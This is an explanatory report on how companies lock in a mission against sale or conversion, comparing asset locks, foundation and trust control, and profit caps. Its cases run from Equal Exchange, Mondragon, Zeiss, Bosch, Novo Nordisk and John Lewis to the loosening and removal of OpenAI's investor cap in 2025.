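A legislature can change a lock set by statute, or end a mutual form, whether or not the members want to sell. In 1986 the British Parliament opened building societies' reserves without any society first asking its members. Italy's parliament went further in 2015 and required the ten largest *banche popolari*, mutual banks with assets of more than €8 billion each, to become joint-stock companies within 18 months, according to Deminor's *Italy's reform of mutual banks*. The decree did not affect cooperatives in general, because these banks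 had their own rules.

Equal Exchange, a Massachusetts worker cooperative that imports fair-trade coffee, chocolate and bananas, wrote its mission lock into its bylaws. Lund (2026), in *Equal Exchange*, reported 125 employees, about 100 of them members, and revenue of $74.3 million in 2025. After paying a dividend to outside investors, the cooperative keeps 60% of the surplus and allocates 40% to members by hours worked. Members usually receive about half of their allocation in cash, and the rest goes into individual capital accounts. When members leave, they receive the money in their account and the price of their membership share, which was $4,659 in 2025. So far, all departing members have received the full amount.

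If the members sell the whole business, Equal Exchange's bylaws (2010) direct the money first to creditors, then to outside investors and members up to the balances in their accounts. The board chooses another alternative trading organisation to receive whatever remains. Nicole Vitello, a vice president at Equal Exchange, called this a "no sell-out clause" in GreenMoney's *Equal Exchange Turns 40*.

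If a buyer paid $60 million for the firm and it owed $20 million, outside investors would get back the roughly $17 million they have put in. Members would receive about $1 million for the investor shares they hold and nearly $500,000 for their membership shares. Under the clause, the remaining $21.5 million or so would go to the other trading organisation. If the 100 members could keep that money, each would gain about $215,000, nearly sixty times a member's average annual profit share over the past twenty years.

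Members could vote to keep the money. Under the 2010 bylaws, two-thirds of the members present at a meeting can repeal any bylaw, and 60% of the membership makes a quorum. With 100 members, 40 votes at a meeting of 60 would be enough to delete the clause. The existing members might never do this, since they joined a firm that pays its highest earner less than five times its lowest. But the bylaws protect the money only as long as those members, and the people they admit, would rather not have it. A clause that sent the existing surplus outside the firm even after a repeal, as Italian law does, would be much harder to get around.

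### Mondragon's divided wealth

Each member of a Mondragon cooperative has an individual capital account, which she can take with her when she leaves. These accounts ease the horizon problem without giving members access to the cooperative's collective reserves.

The cooperatives also support one another. *Inter-cooperation Mechanisms in Mondragon* (Arando and Arenaza Bengoa, 2018) describes a central fund to which most members contribute 10% of their profits each year. It also describes a solidarity fund, financed by 2% of the industrial cooperatives' gross surplus, that can cover up to half of a cooperative's losses. Some subgroups also pool their results. In the Fagor subgroup, profitable firms contributed 15% to 35% of their profits, and unprofitable firms passed all their losses to the pool.

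These arrangements did not save Fagor Electrodomésticos, the group's oldest and largest industrial cooperative, which made household appliances and filed for bankruptcy in October 2013. Fagor had asked the group for another €170 million. According to NCEO's *Mondragon's Fagor Cooperative Declares Bankruptcy*, the group's council had already provided €300 million and refused to give more, saying it would not secure the firm's future. The council promised instead to help the 5,600 employees find jobs at other cooperatives, retire early or get training.

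Fagor failed for reasons other than members cashing in. Researchers have blamed the collapse of Spain's housing market and cheap competition from abroad, but Basterretxea, Cornforth and Heras-Saizarbitoria (2020), in *Corporate governance as a key aspect in the failure of worker cooperatives*, argued that the firm's governance also contributed. In 2005 managers proposed borrowing heavily to buy Brandt, the leading French appliance maker, and 82% of members in the general assembly approved. Earlier studies had found that many members could not understand the financial information they received, and an asset lock does not help members judge an acquisition.

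The asset lock also did not stop Fagor from drifting towards conventional ownership. At its peak in 2006, the firm employed 10,543 people in six countries, and it did not offer membership to staff of the foreign companies it bought. An asset lock does not remove the incentive Ben-Ner described, to hire employees instead of admitting members, because members still divide each year's profit.

The Mondragon group lost two of its strongest members in December 2022, when the lift maker Orona and the industrial group Ulma voted to leave. Naiz's *Ulma y Orona abandonan la Corporación Mondragon* (2022) gave the votes in favour as 80% at Ulma and 72% at Orona, while NCEO's *Two Coops Leave the Mondragon Corporation* gave 81% and 70%. The two cooperatives accounted for about 15% of the group's sales. The group could not stop them because its member cooperatives may leave at any time, as Irizar and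 Ampo did in 2008.

Money was probably a minor motive. Co-op News' *New trouble for Mondragon as two industrial co-ops leave the fold* reported that the departing firms would no longer pay 10% of their profits into the common fund. Ulma had made €75 million, so it would save around €7.5 million a year, or roughly €1,400 for each of its 5,426 employees. The same report described a long dispute over autonomy, in which the two firms complained of interference and the group rejected their proposal for a looser relationship. Both firms planned to keep insuring their members through Mondragon's welfare fund.

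Orona's and Ulma's members could leave the group without selling their firms or dividing the reserves. The lock on each cooperative's own wealth held, but the promise to share profits with weaker cooperatives failed when the firms with the most to contribute withdrew. A company that expects its successful subsidiaries to fund a common mission needs a rule about who can leave and what they must pay to do so, as well as a rule about sales.

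### Whether an asset lock starves a firm of capital

Outside investors who can never share in a rise in the firm's value get only a modest dividend, so most would rather put their money elsewhere. The firm must then rely on retained profits, loans and money from people who like what it does. If this leaves it too small or too indebted to compete, the lock that protects its mission will have ruined the business.

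The British building societies Halifax, Alliance & Leicester, Northern Rock and Woolwich all cited easier access to capital when they converted. Cook and colleagues found evidence against this argument. According to a 1999 analysts' report, the societies that converted had been better capitalised than those that stayed mutual, and after converting they all set out to lower their capital ratios. Research on American life insurers similarly found that mutuals with more free cash were more likely to convert. Large reserves seem to have encouraged conversion because there was more money to hand out. Mutuals that did need money could issue debt, and several, including Nationwide, sold special interest-bearing securities.

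This is persuasive for old institutions with a century of profits behind them, but much less so for a young firm. Equal Exchange began selling non-voting shares in 1989 with a target dividend of 5% and no prospect of a capital gain, and Lund reported that it took a decade to raise the first $1 million. More than 500 outside investors now hold about $17 million of the shares, and new issues usually sell out within months. But a business that needed its first $100 million within a year could not have waited for investors like these.

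Italy eases the problem by requiring cooperatives to save and taxing those savings less. It also lets them admit investor members, who may hold up to a third of the votes and a third of the board seats. The sector has some 70,000 cooperatives and 1.1 million workers, so a compulsory asset lock need not stop firms from forming. But taxpayers bear part of the cost, and a company that writes an asset lock into its own charter cannot count on the same help.

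Fagor's failure gives the objection some support. The insolvency administrator listed heavy debt among the causes. Fagor had borrowed mainly to buy Brandt, and a conventional company could have paid for at least part of the purchase by issuing shares. But buying Brandt may itself have been a mistake, in which case easier access to capital would only have let Fagor's members make a larger one.

A lock on the entire sale price is hardly realistic for a company that needs billions of dollars for computing, but a narrower one might be. The purpose is to prevent people who can vote for a sale from gaining by it, so the lock could cover only the money that would otherwise go to staff or to whoever controls the board. Investors could keep a full claim on the price as long as they had no vote on the sale. The company would still depend on these investors, who would profit from a sale and could make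 further funding conditional on one.

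## Giving control to a foundation or trust

A founder can let a foundation or trust, which nobody owns, decide whether to sell the company. Unlike under an asset lock, which keeps the sale money from the people who vote on a sale, investors and staff may still own valuable shares and would receive the money, but they don't have the vote.

The board members of a foundation or trust can't pocket the proceeds of a sale, though there is a small risk that they pay themselves too much in directors' fees. Thomsen (2018), in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, noted that Denmark's foundation regulator occasionally intervenes over board pay. Most Danish foundation boards also choose their own successors. Researchers have found no sign that firms under these boards do worse than firms whose foundations have outsiders choosing some board members, even though self-appointment could keep incompetent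 people in charge.

### Zeiss, where the foundation owns everything

Ernst Abbe, a scientist and co-owner of the Zeiss optical works in Jena, created the Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung in 1889. According to the foundation, he gave it his shares in Zeiss and in the glassmaker Schott in 1891, along with Roderich Zeiss's shares. The first charter had 17 paragraphs and dealt mainly with funding science at the University of Jena. The 1896 statute had 122 paragraphs and served as the constitution of both the foundation and the companies.

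Abbe wanted the foundation to preserve the companies, fund research and look after employees. glasstec's *125 Years of the Carl Zeiss Foundation* reports that the 1896 statute gave staff social rights that became standard in German labour law only decades later. Staff had these rights as employees and owned no shares, so they had nothing to sell if somebody offered a high price for the business.

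The foundation still holds 100% of the capital and votes in both companies, according to the Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung's (2024) introduction to its statute. The companies therefore have no outside shareholders who could accept a takeover bid or sue the foundation for refusing one. The foundation also survived the division of Germany and now has legal seats in Heidenheim, in the west, and Jena, in the former East.

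Abbe's rules for running the companies did not last as well as his purpose. In 2003 the foundation thoroughly revised the statute, and in 2004 it turned Zeiss and Schott into separate stock corporations to give them the freedom to operate as global businesses. Anyone drafting a lock today could avoid some of this trouble by putting the purpose and control rights in the document that is hardest to change and leaving everything else to ordinary company rules.

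A company wholly owned by a foundation can't sell shares to raise money, or give them to staff, without ending that complete ownership. Schröder and Thomsen (2025), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, describe a foundation that uses its proceeds to meet the group's capital needs, share surplus with employees and support research. A profitable lens maker can fund itself this way, but a company that loses money for years while it builds data centres needs money from outside.

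### Bosch, where the charity has no vote

At Bosch, a charitable foundation holds most of the capital and a trust holds most of the votes. The foundation, Robert Bosch Stiftung, holds 94% of the capital (Bosch, 2026). It has transferred its votes to the trust, Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand, whose task is to safeguard the company's long-term existence and financial independence. According to Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Bosch Family Restructures Stake in Robert Bosch GmbH* (2020), the founder's family gave nearly all of its 7.4% stake to nonprofit entities and kept 0.001% of the capital, which carries about 7% of the votes. The Industrietreuhand holds the rest, about 93%.

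Robert Bosch Stiftung's *The Bosch Constitution* explains the split as a way to let the charity work for the common good without involving it in the company's business. Thomsen attributed the split to tax rules in Baden-Württemberg, the company's home state, which grants tax exemption only to foundations that stay out of the management of the firms they own. Both explanations may well be true.

The split means that the voting body has no interest in a high share price, unlike OpenAI's foundation. If a buyer offered €50 billion for Bosch, the Stiftung would receive €47 billion for its charitable work but have no vote on the offer. The Industrietreuhand could accept, but it would then lose the company it exists to protect and get none of the money.

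The weakness of this design is that nobody with money at stake is watching the members of the voting body. Dutch companies have often used foundations that hold votes but no claim to profits as a defence against takeovers. Thomsen described these foundations as effectively controlled, or at least influenced, by the company's own managers. One of them held 63% of the votes at the retailer Royal Ahold, and Thomsen thought the structure had contributed to the company's accounting scandal. A voting body can protect managers as easily as it can protect a mission, so its members need to be independent of the managers they supervise.

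German law gives staff some control without giving them shares. In companies with more than 2,000 employees, staff elect half of the supervisory board. They can't sell this right, and they lose it when they leave.

### Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg, where a minority of the capital is enough

Denmark's large listed companies combine foundation control with outside money. Novo Nordisk, which makes insulin and weight-loss drugs, has A shares that carry ten times the votes of its B shares. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns all the A shares through a holding company, Novo Holdings, and the B shares trade on the stock market. In November 2024 Novo Holdings had 28.05% of the capital and 77.28% of the votes, according to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*.

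Some of that holding was in B shares. The A shares alone made up about 24% of the capital, and their voting power follows from a simple formula, where *a* is the A shares' fraction of the capital:

Share of votes = 10*a* ÷ (10*a* + 1 − *a*)

With *a* at 24%, this gives 76% of the votes. The A shares would keep a majority until *a* fell to one-eleventh, or about 9%. Novo Nordisk could therefore issue roughly 1.6 new B shares for every existing share before the A shares lost that majority. This makes the design more attractive than Zeiss's for a company that needs a lot of capital, if investors will buy shares with so few votes. Thomsen wrote that institutional investors in Denmark had refused to take part in such share issues in recent decades, so there had been no new ones.

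The foundation can't amend the company's articles alone, even though it holds a majority of the votes. An amendment needs two-thirds of the votes cast and two-thirds of the capital represented at the meeting, according to Novo Nordisk's annual report. If every share were represented, the foundation would need support from shareholders with another 39% of the capital. Outside shareholders couldn't amend the articles without the foundation either, since they have less than a quarter of the votes.

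The foundation's own articles also forbid it to part with the A shares, according to Novo Nordisk's *Ownership and share model*. A Danish foundation needs the regulator's approval to change its articles. Foundations can still loosen such rules. In 2007 the Carlsberg Foundation, which Schröder and Thomsen cite as an example of control lasting well over a century, relaxed its rule on how much of the brewer it had to own.

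A foundation can also give up control altogether. The Wellcome Trust used to control the British drug company Wellcome, which later merged with Glaxo, and the trust is now purely a charity. Thomsen noted that one reason given for the merger was that it was best for the company. The trust's members didn't get rich from the merger, but a charter that only bans private gain doesn't prevent members from concluding that the trust would do more good with other investments than with a drug company.

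American founders can't easily copy the Danish model. A 1969 tax law limits a foundation, together with people connected to it, to 20% of a company's voting stock. A foundation that exceeds the limit pays a tax of 10% of the excess, and then 200% if it still hasn't sold the excess. Thomsen found only one US company that came close to foundation ownership, the chocolate maker Hershey, which a trust controls.

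### The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaces the board

The foundation used its votes in late 2025. Novo Nordisk had issued several profit warnings, changed its chief executive and lost ground in the market for obesity drugs. The board proposed adding a few members with new skills and keeping the rest, but the foundation wanted much bigger changes. Novo Nordisk (2025) announced in October that they could not agree and that, because the foundation held a majority of the votes, the board would call a shareholders' meeting to elect new directors.

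On 14 November the chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors stepped down. Shareholders elected four replacements. The new chair was Lars Rebien Sørensen, who had run the company from 2000 to 2016 and already chaired the foundation. Nobody had held both posts before, and BNN Bloomberg's *Novo Nordisk shareholders approve new board chair* (2025) reported concerns that he was amassing too much power.

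The episode shows that the foundation really does control the company, since a board that disagreed with it was gone within a month even though other investors owned 72% of the capital. It doesn't show whether the foundation would use that control to protect its purpose when doing so cost the company money, because the dispute was only over how to revive the business. The foundation's purposes include a stable basis for the company's commercial work, and the company's success pays for its grants, so it had the same reasons as any large shareholder to want better results.

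It also brought the foundation and the company closer together, which may hurt the company's performance. Hansmann and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies perform better when more distance separates the foundation's board from the company's management. They suggested that distance leads the foundation's board to view the company much as an outside owner would. Sørensen seems to accept a similar view. He told investors that the foundation did not want such a procedure in future and that he planned to stay for two or three years, according to BioSpace's *Novo foundation replaces pharma's board, revealing deep divisions over leadership*.

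Staff played little part. The four directors whom employees had elected kept their seats while the board shrank from twelve members to nine, so their share of the seats rose.

### John Lewis and the £100,000 windfall

Staff played a much larger part at John Lewis, the British department store group that also owns the Waitrose supermarkets. On 18 April 1929 the founder's son, Spedan Lewis, signed a settlement that transferred his shares to trustees, who were to hold them on behalf of the staff, according to a history by the John Lewis Partnership. Employees, whom the company calls partners, have no shares to sell, but in a good year everyone from shelf-stackers to the chairman receives a bonus of the same percentage of salary.

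This arrangement gives staff a share of current profits but no claim on the firm's sale price, so any money they received from a sale would be pure gain. In May 1998 a short item in the Daily Telegraph estimated that gain at about £100,000 each. According to the New Statesman, the calculation simply divided a supposed stock market value of £3.5 billion to £4.2 billion among about 40,000 staff.

The idea spread quickly, soon after millions of building society members had received windfalls of their own. By the summer of 1999 newspapers were estimating a windfall of £70,000 to £100,000 per partner, though The Independent suggested that some could receive considerably more. For a partner earning £15,000 a year, £70,000 would equal about 25 years of bonuses at the 1999 rate of 19% of salary. A member of the firm's central council, which was mostly elected by staff, asked for a debate on a sale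 at its September meeting.

The chairman, Sir Stuart Hampson, fought the proposal in the staff newspaper, the Gazette. He wrote that he would have "no hesitation" in leading the opposition to any attempt to destroy the partnership, and told staff that they wouldn't get £100,000 each even if the company floated. But his main advantage was legal. The Independent reported him as saying that there could be no ballot because the trust existed for future staff as well as current staff. The partners of 1999 couldn't consent to a sale on behalf of people the firm hadn't yet hired. The company also said that breaking the trust would take an Act of Parliament.

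Supporters of a sale couldn't take over the council either, because anyone who wanted to join it first had to agree in writing to uphold Spedan Lewis's constitution. The Independent pointed out that at a building society, a candidate who favoured conversion could have stood for the board, as five had done at Nationwide two years earlier. John Lewis's council rejected the idea of a sale in September. A year later, in The Independent's *John Lewis profits slump as shoppers demand price cuts*, Hampson called the issue dead and buried, though bonuses had fallen from 22% of salary to 19% in 1999 and were likely to fall further.

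Nobody found out how a ballot would have gone. Hampson counted 62 letters to the Gazette in favour of a sale and about 71 against, from a staff of nearly 40,000. The Independent concluded from the same letters page that most of the writers wanted the money. Too few people wrote for either account to be much of a guide to what the staff as a whole wanted. The result is stronger evidence for the legal design than for the loyalty of the staff, because the design would have worked whichever way they felt.

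It was also an easier test than it looks, because no buyer had signed an offer and no bank had committed itself to the valuation. Parliament had allowed building societies to convert into companies only thirteen years earlier, so getting an Act of Parliament would have been difficult but not unrealistic. With a firm offer, 39,000 people could have lobbied for an Act.

### When the trust needs money

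In 2023 the pressure to change John Lewis's ownership came from its managers. The chairwoman, Sharon White, considered selling a stake in the business to an outside investor, which would have given someone other than the staff a claim on its profits. The group had closed about a third of its department stores. According to The Week's *Is it all change at John Lewis?*, it had lost £517 million before tax in 2020–21, £27 million the next year and £234 million in 2022–23.

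She couldn't have done this on her own authority. Retail Gazette's *John Lewis Partnership trustees could block dilution plans* (2023) explained that the trustees could challenge a sale they thought compromised the aims of the trust. They could call a meeting of the council at any time, and if its members agreed with them, they could start a process to dismiss her. A similar safeguard would be useful in any company where managers are more likely than staff to propose loosening the mission lock. But it wouldn't solve the financial problem that led to the proposal. A firm that can't sell shares has few other ways to raise money after three years of losses, and trustees who block an investor still have to find the money somewhere else.

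The losses also showed that a bonus does not fully replace shares. By March 2024 the group was profitable again but paid no bonus, for only the third time since 1953. The company said it was better to invest in the business and in basic pay, which most partners reportedly preferred (Fortune, 2024). Staff who had earned bonuses in good years held no shares that would regain value as the business recovered.

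An AI company would find it hard to pay its staff in cash bonuses instead of stock. If OpenAI had replaced its 2025 stock awards with cash bonuses of the same size, they would have used up nearly half its revenue while it was also paying for computers. Bonuses suit a business that makes steady profits and doesn't have to outbid rivals for a few thousand specialists.

### When staff distrust the trust

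In the earlier cases, the trust or foundation protected the mission from others, but staff at the Guardian Media Group thought they were protecting it from the group's owner, the Scott Trust. In 2024 the trust planned to transfer the Observer, Britain's oldest Sunday newspaper, to Tortoise Media, a digital start-up that said it had £20 million to invest in the paper.

About 500 Guardian and Observer journalists chose to strike for 48 hours from 4 December (Ponsford, 2024, *Guardian strike*). It was the first strike at the Guardian since 1971 (Phillips, 2024, *Observer staff rally against the sale of their newspaper*). Staff had already passed a motion of no confidence in the trust's 12-person board. Some were worried about their jobs, since 70 people worked on the Observer, but they also said they were fighting for the paper's survival.

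The trust's chair, Ole Jacob Sunde, offered new assurances about the Observer's future hours before the strike began. The trust then approved the sale to Tortoise while the journalists were still on strike. *Scott Trust and Guardian management face staff fury over Observer sale* (Ponsford, 2024) reported that staff openly jeered Sunde and the Guardian's editor at a meeting the next morning. The two companies signed the deal on 18 December. The trust agreed to invest in Tortoise and became one of its main shareholders, so it kept an interest in the paper but no longer owned it.

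The journalists had no shares in the group, and the trust's members could not keep the proceeds for themselves. The two sides disagreed about what the trust owed to one of its newspapers, and the lack of a profit motive did not settle that. It may even have made the argument more bitter, since each side could sincerely claim to be defending the mission.

The strike seems to have won staff some assurances but not the decision they wanted. They had no formal way to remove the trustees, whereas the council at John Lewis can at least start the process of removing the head of the company. Whether staff should have such a power depends on which risk a founder fears more. If staff can dismiss trustees, they can more easily correct a board that misreads the mission, but they might also dismiss trustees for refusing a lucrative sale. The second risk is small when staff own no shares and grows as they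 receive more.

### Whether foundation-owned companies last longer

The main evidence on whether foundation-owned companies survive comes from Denmark, where they are common enough for statistical study. *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned firms with about 50,000 other limited companies, using data from 2003 to 2012 and leaving out financial firms. It estimated that 30% of the foundation-owned firms would survive beyond the age of 40, compared with 10% of the others.

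Much of that gap could arise because founders typically transfer their shares to a foundation about 30 years after starting the business. Suppose 100 companies start in the same year and 60 fail before they are 30. If the founders of ten surviving companies then transfer their shares to foundations, all ten foundation-owned companies will have reached 30, but only because the other 60 failed before the age at which founders make the transfer.

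To remove this head start, the authors looked only at firms that had already reached the age of 30. By 60, 30% of the foundation-owned firms had gone, compared with 80% of the others, an even wider gap than before. But the foundation-owned firms were also much larger, with an average of 817 employees compared with 38, and big companies close less often. The authors reported that foundation-owned firms survived longer among large firms too, but the percentages above compare companies of all sizes.

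Family firms make a fairer comparison, because they also have committed owners. When Thomsen and colleagues controlled for size, profitability and industry, foundation-owned firms were less likely than companies in general to disappear in a given year, but not significantly less likely than family firms. Over a decade, a family that wanted to keep its business may have done about as well as a foundation. A foundation's advantage should grow over longer periods, since it has no heirs who might want to sell, but ten years of data can't show that.

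The study also counted a company as gone if it closed after another firm took it over. This makes sense for judging a mission lock, since a takeover often ends the mission, but it makes it hard to say why foundation-owned firms survive. If a foundation's charter forbids it to sell, its company will be less likely to be taken over, even if the business is mediocre. The sample also contains only companies that foundations still controlled in 2003, so a company whose foundation had already sold it, as Wellcome's did in Britain, would not be counted among the failures.

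The paper concedes that a selection effect is very likely. Founders probably choose a foundation when their company suits one, with steady cash flow and plenty of equity. It warns that forcing the form on companies in general would probably be a mistake.

### Whether the lock makes a company weaker

Survival alone doesn't show that a company is doing well, so profit and growth matter too. In the newest and broadest study, Schröder and Thomsen compared 296 listed companies around the world between 2001 and 2020. Foundations controlled 97 of them, and each of these was matched with others of similar size in the same industry. The foundation-owned firms earned an average return of 12.1% on their assets, against 10% for the rest. Their market value was 1.63 times the book value of their assets, against 1.32 for the rest.

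Schröder and Thomsen tried to rule out selection. They argued that foundations had held their stakes for 44 years on average, and that no founder could have predicted profits that far ahead. They also looked at the 2008 financial crisis, which hit companies whose ownership was already fixed, and found that the value of foundation-owned firms held up better afterwards. Neither test is decisive. A founder could pick a business with a strong brand or patents without predicting its profits 44 years ahead, and a company with little debt would do well in a crisis whoever owned it. Schröder and Thomsen concluded only that foundation ownership was financially competitive, not superior. Several foundations that own companies, including Carlsberg's and Novo Nordisk's, helped pay for their research.

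The best evidence on cause and effect comes from companies that changed owners. A Danish study described in Thomsen's review compared firms that switched to foundation ownership with similar firms that didn't, and found no significant difference in performance afterwards. This fits the idea that good companies end up owned by foundations, which then neither help nor harm them much.

Foundation ownership seems to slow a company's growth. Danish foundation-owned companies grew by 4.8% a year between 2000 and 2012, while other firms grew by 6.7%. Over twelve years, those rates would make a foundation-owned company 76% larger and another firm 118% larger. Block and Fathollahi (2022), in *Foundation ownership and firm growth*, found a similar pattern when they compared 204 foundation-owned firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland with 204 comparable firms. The foundation-owned firms' sales grew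 2.33 percentage points less each year, though their workforces grew no more slowly. The gap in sales was widest among the fastest-growing firms, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to use this structure at an AI company. The likely reason is that foundations avoid borrowing heavily or issuing shares that would dilute their control, and very fast growth usually requires one or the other.

Thomsen's review cites a German study of 52 announcements that a foundation would change its stake in a listed company. Share prices rose after the 22 announcements of a reduction and did not fall significantly after the 30 announcements of an increase. The rise is a rare market estimate of how much value a company might gain from a looser lock. It doesn't contradict the high valuations that Schröder and Thomsen found, since a good company controlled by a foundation could be worth even more without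 one.

None of these figures measure whether the companies stuck to their purposes. *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (2025) comes closest. It found that listed foundation-owned firms had higher environmental and social scores than matched companies between 2003 and 2020, and kept up their environmental and social work during the financial crisis. High scores may reflect a real commitment, but a profitable company can also earn them by doing things that cost it very little.

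### Staff with little to sell

Staff own no part of Zeiss or the Guardian Media Group, because a foundation or trust owns the whole company. At Bosch, a charity, the founder's family and the company itself hold all the capital. John Lewis's employees, called partners, have a bonus and a council instead of shares. Novo Nordisk's employees can own its listed B shares, but these carry few votes. The company says it can't determine exactly how much of its stock its employees and directors hold.

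The good record of foundations and trusts comes almost entirely from companies where staff had little or nothing to gain by removing the lock. The main exception is John Lewis in 1999, where the windfall under discussion averaged about £100,000 per employee. At Anthropic, where a trust also chooses most of the directors, staff awards average tens of millions of dollars. No foundation or trust in Thomsen's studies is known to have held out against a workforce with that much at stake.

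## Capping what investors and staff can earn

An investor or employee who has reached a profit cap has no financial reason to push for the company to grow further, but does have a reason to want the cap raised. OpenAI's cap, the best known, lasted from March 2019 until October 2025.

### The terms OpenAI offered in 2019

OpenAI was a nonprofit when it concluded that it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff. It set up OpenAI LP, a limited partnership controlled by the nonprofit's board, with investors and employees as limited partners. Each partner would agree in advance to a cap on their returns, and the nonprofit would own any returns above it (OpenAI, 2019).

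The first investors, who included Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, could receive up to 100 times their investment. TechCrunch calculated that a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before the cap applied. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors. Microsoft, which invested that July, was not in the first round and had different terms, according to Fortune (2019). By 2021 Altman was describing the cap as "single digits now", apparently meaning the cap for new investors. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, which collected these statements, concluded that OpenAI was better described as a company that negotiated caps with its investors than as a "capped-profit company".

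The partnership also had rules to stop directors' financial interests from influencing decisions about the mission. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the partnership at any time. Those who did could not vote on decisions where the partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including any decision about payouts. Investors and employees signed agreements that the mission came first, even if it cost them some or all of their stake. But OpenAI said it might update the arrangement "as the world changes".

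Staff received profit units instead of stock options and restricted stock units, as Sherwood News noted. Because staff had invested no money, their cap was reportedly set at ten times the value of the units when OpenAI granted them. The staff terms were never as clear in public as those of the first investors.

OpenAI employees could sell their units before the company made a profit. In an early tender offer, investors bought units from staff (Victor and Woo, *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*). In another tender offer, in December 2024, about 400 current and former employees could sell up to $1.6 billion of their holdings to the Japanese investor SoftBank, according to Fortune (2024), an average of $4 million each if they sold the full amount. A cap can hold down the price in such a sale long before the company pays out any profit, because no sensible buyer will pay more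 for a unit than it can ever return, unless they expect the cap to be removed.

### Who would have been paid first

Fortune (2023), reporting on Microsoft's investment that year, saw documents that set out the order in which OpenAI would distribute its profits. Once OpenAI made a profit, "first close partners" would get their original investment back. Microsoft would then take 75% of profits until it had recovered its own investment, and after that nearly half until it reached its cap. The nonprofit would receive whatever remained after OpenAI had paid investors and employees all they were due.

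Microsoft's total return was capped at $105 billion, the $13 billion it had invested plus $92 billion in profit (Fortune, 2023). That is about eight times its investment, which fits Altman's remark about single digits.

How long the nonprofit would have waited depends heavily on how profitable OpenAI became. If OpenAI made a profit of $10 billion a year and Microsoft's later share was 49%, Microsoft would recover its $13 billion in less than two years but need almost 19 more to collect the remaining $92 billion allowed under its cap. With profits of $100 billion a year, it would reach the cap in about two years. OpenAI was losing money at the time of these documents, so such payouts were a long way off.

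### Why success puts a cap under pressure

Suppose a smaller partnership has promised its investors a total of up to $9 billion and its 100 employees a total of up to $1 billion. A nonprofit owns everything above that $10 billion. The partners then propose to replace the caps with ordinary shares, of which the nonprofit would get 26%, the employees 7.4% and the investors 66.6%. The table shows what each group would receive, assuming investors and employees share any shortfall in proportion to their caps.

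| Total paid out over the firm's life | Nonprofit with caps | Nonprofit with shares | Change for each employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $0 | $1.3 billion | −$1.3 million |
| $12 billion | $2 billion | $3.1 billion | −$1.1 million |
| $50 billion | $40 billion | $13 billion | +$27 million |
| $200 billion | $190 billion | $52 billion | +$138 million |

The partners gain from the change only if the firm eventually pays out more than about $13.5 billion. If they all expect less than that when they sign, the cap costs them almost nothing and they will happily accept it. The cap becomes expensive once the firm looks likely to succeed, and by then the employees are also much harder to replace. That is also when the nonprofit's claim is worth most and everyone the nonprofit depends on would like to take it away.

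The nonprofit might still agree to remove the caps if that made the firm much bigger. But if the firm would have paid out $50 billion with caps, it would have to pay out about $154 billion without them for a 26% stake to match the $40 billion the nonprofit gave up.

### How OpenAI loosened the cap and then removed it

The first reported loosening came well before OpenAI restructured. In 2023 The Information and The Economist reported that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* noted that OpenAI had not acknowledged the change. At that rate the cap would double in less than four years. After ten increases, the investor who put in $10 million could receive about $6.2 billion instead of $1 billion. The cap would never limit an investor whose stake grew by less than 20% a year.

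In 2024 OpenAI planned to go further and separate its business from the nonprofit's control. In May 2025 it said the nonprofit would stay in charge after all, but it dropped the cap anyway. OpenAI still had to settle with Microsoft, whose reported claim to about 49% of profits had complicated the restructuring, according to The Decoder. The two companies reached a provisional agreement that September. The same month, Taylor (2025) announced in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that the nonprofit would get a stake worth more than $100 billion.

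OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. The attorneys general of Delaware and California chose not to oppose it (Fortune, 2025). In May 2026, a jury rejected Elon Musk's claims against the company (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new public benefit corporation, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. All now own ordinary stock with no cap on its value, though the Foundation also has special rights to appoint and remove directors.

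The Foundation also received a warrant, which is a right to acquire more shares later at a set price. It can use the warrant only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and it gets more shares the further the price is above that level. A tenfold rise over 15 years requires average growth of about 16.6% a year. OpenAI called the extra equity "significant" but did not say how many shares the Foundation would get at a given price, so outsiders cannot value the warrant properly.

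The directors do not seem to have removed the cap to enrich themselves. OpenAI classed seven of the Foundation's eight directors as independent, and the eighth, Altman, owned no equity as of February 2026. The directors approved the terms unanimously, so the 2019 rule barring directors with a stake from voting on payouts would probably not have saved the cap. OpenAI said it needed a structure that would let it raise capital and attract and retain talent. If that is right, the board removed the cap because the company still needed the investors and staff whose earnings it limited.

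In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, a hostile but detailed account, Zvi Mowshowitz disputed the argument about capital. He accepted that new investors might insist on uncapped shares, but thought this was no reason to lift the cap on money that earlier investors had already put in. OpenAI could have sold uncapped shares to new investors and kept the cap on existing ones. The most likely explanation is that it needed Microsoft's agreement, and Microsoft had little reason to accept a deal that kept its own cap.

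Microsoft did well out of the change. On the first day, its new stake was worth $30 billion more than the most it could have received under the 2023 terms, and it would have had to wait years for that money. This comparison may slightly overstate the gain, because the reported 20% increases might have raised Microsoft's cap too. Microsoft also gave up some rights, including its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, although OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

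### What the nonprofit gave up

OpenAI argues that ordinary shares fund the Foundation's mission sooner than the old terms would have. Taylor wrote that the nonprofit now had a direct path to major resources before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning AI that can do most work as well as people can. Under the old terms, it might have waited decades for its first dollar or never received one. The Foundation has made an initial commitment of $25 billion to health research and to protecting society against AI's risks.

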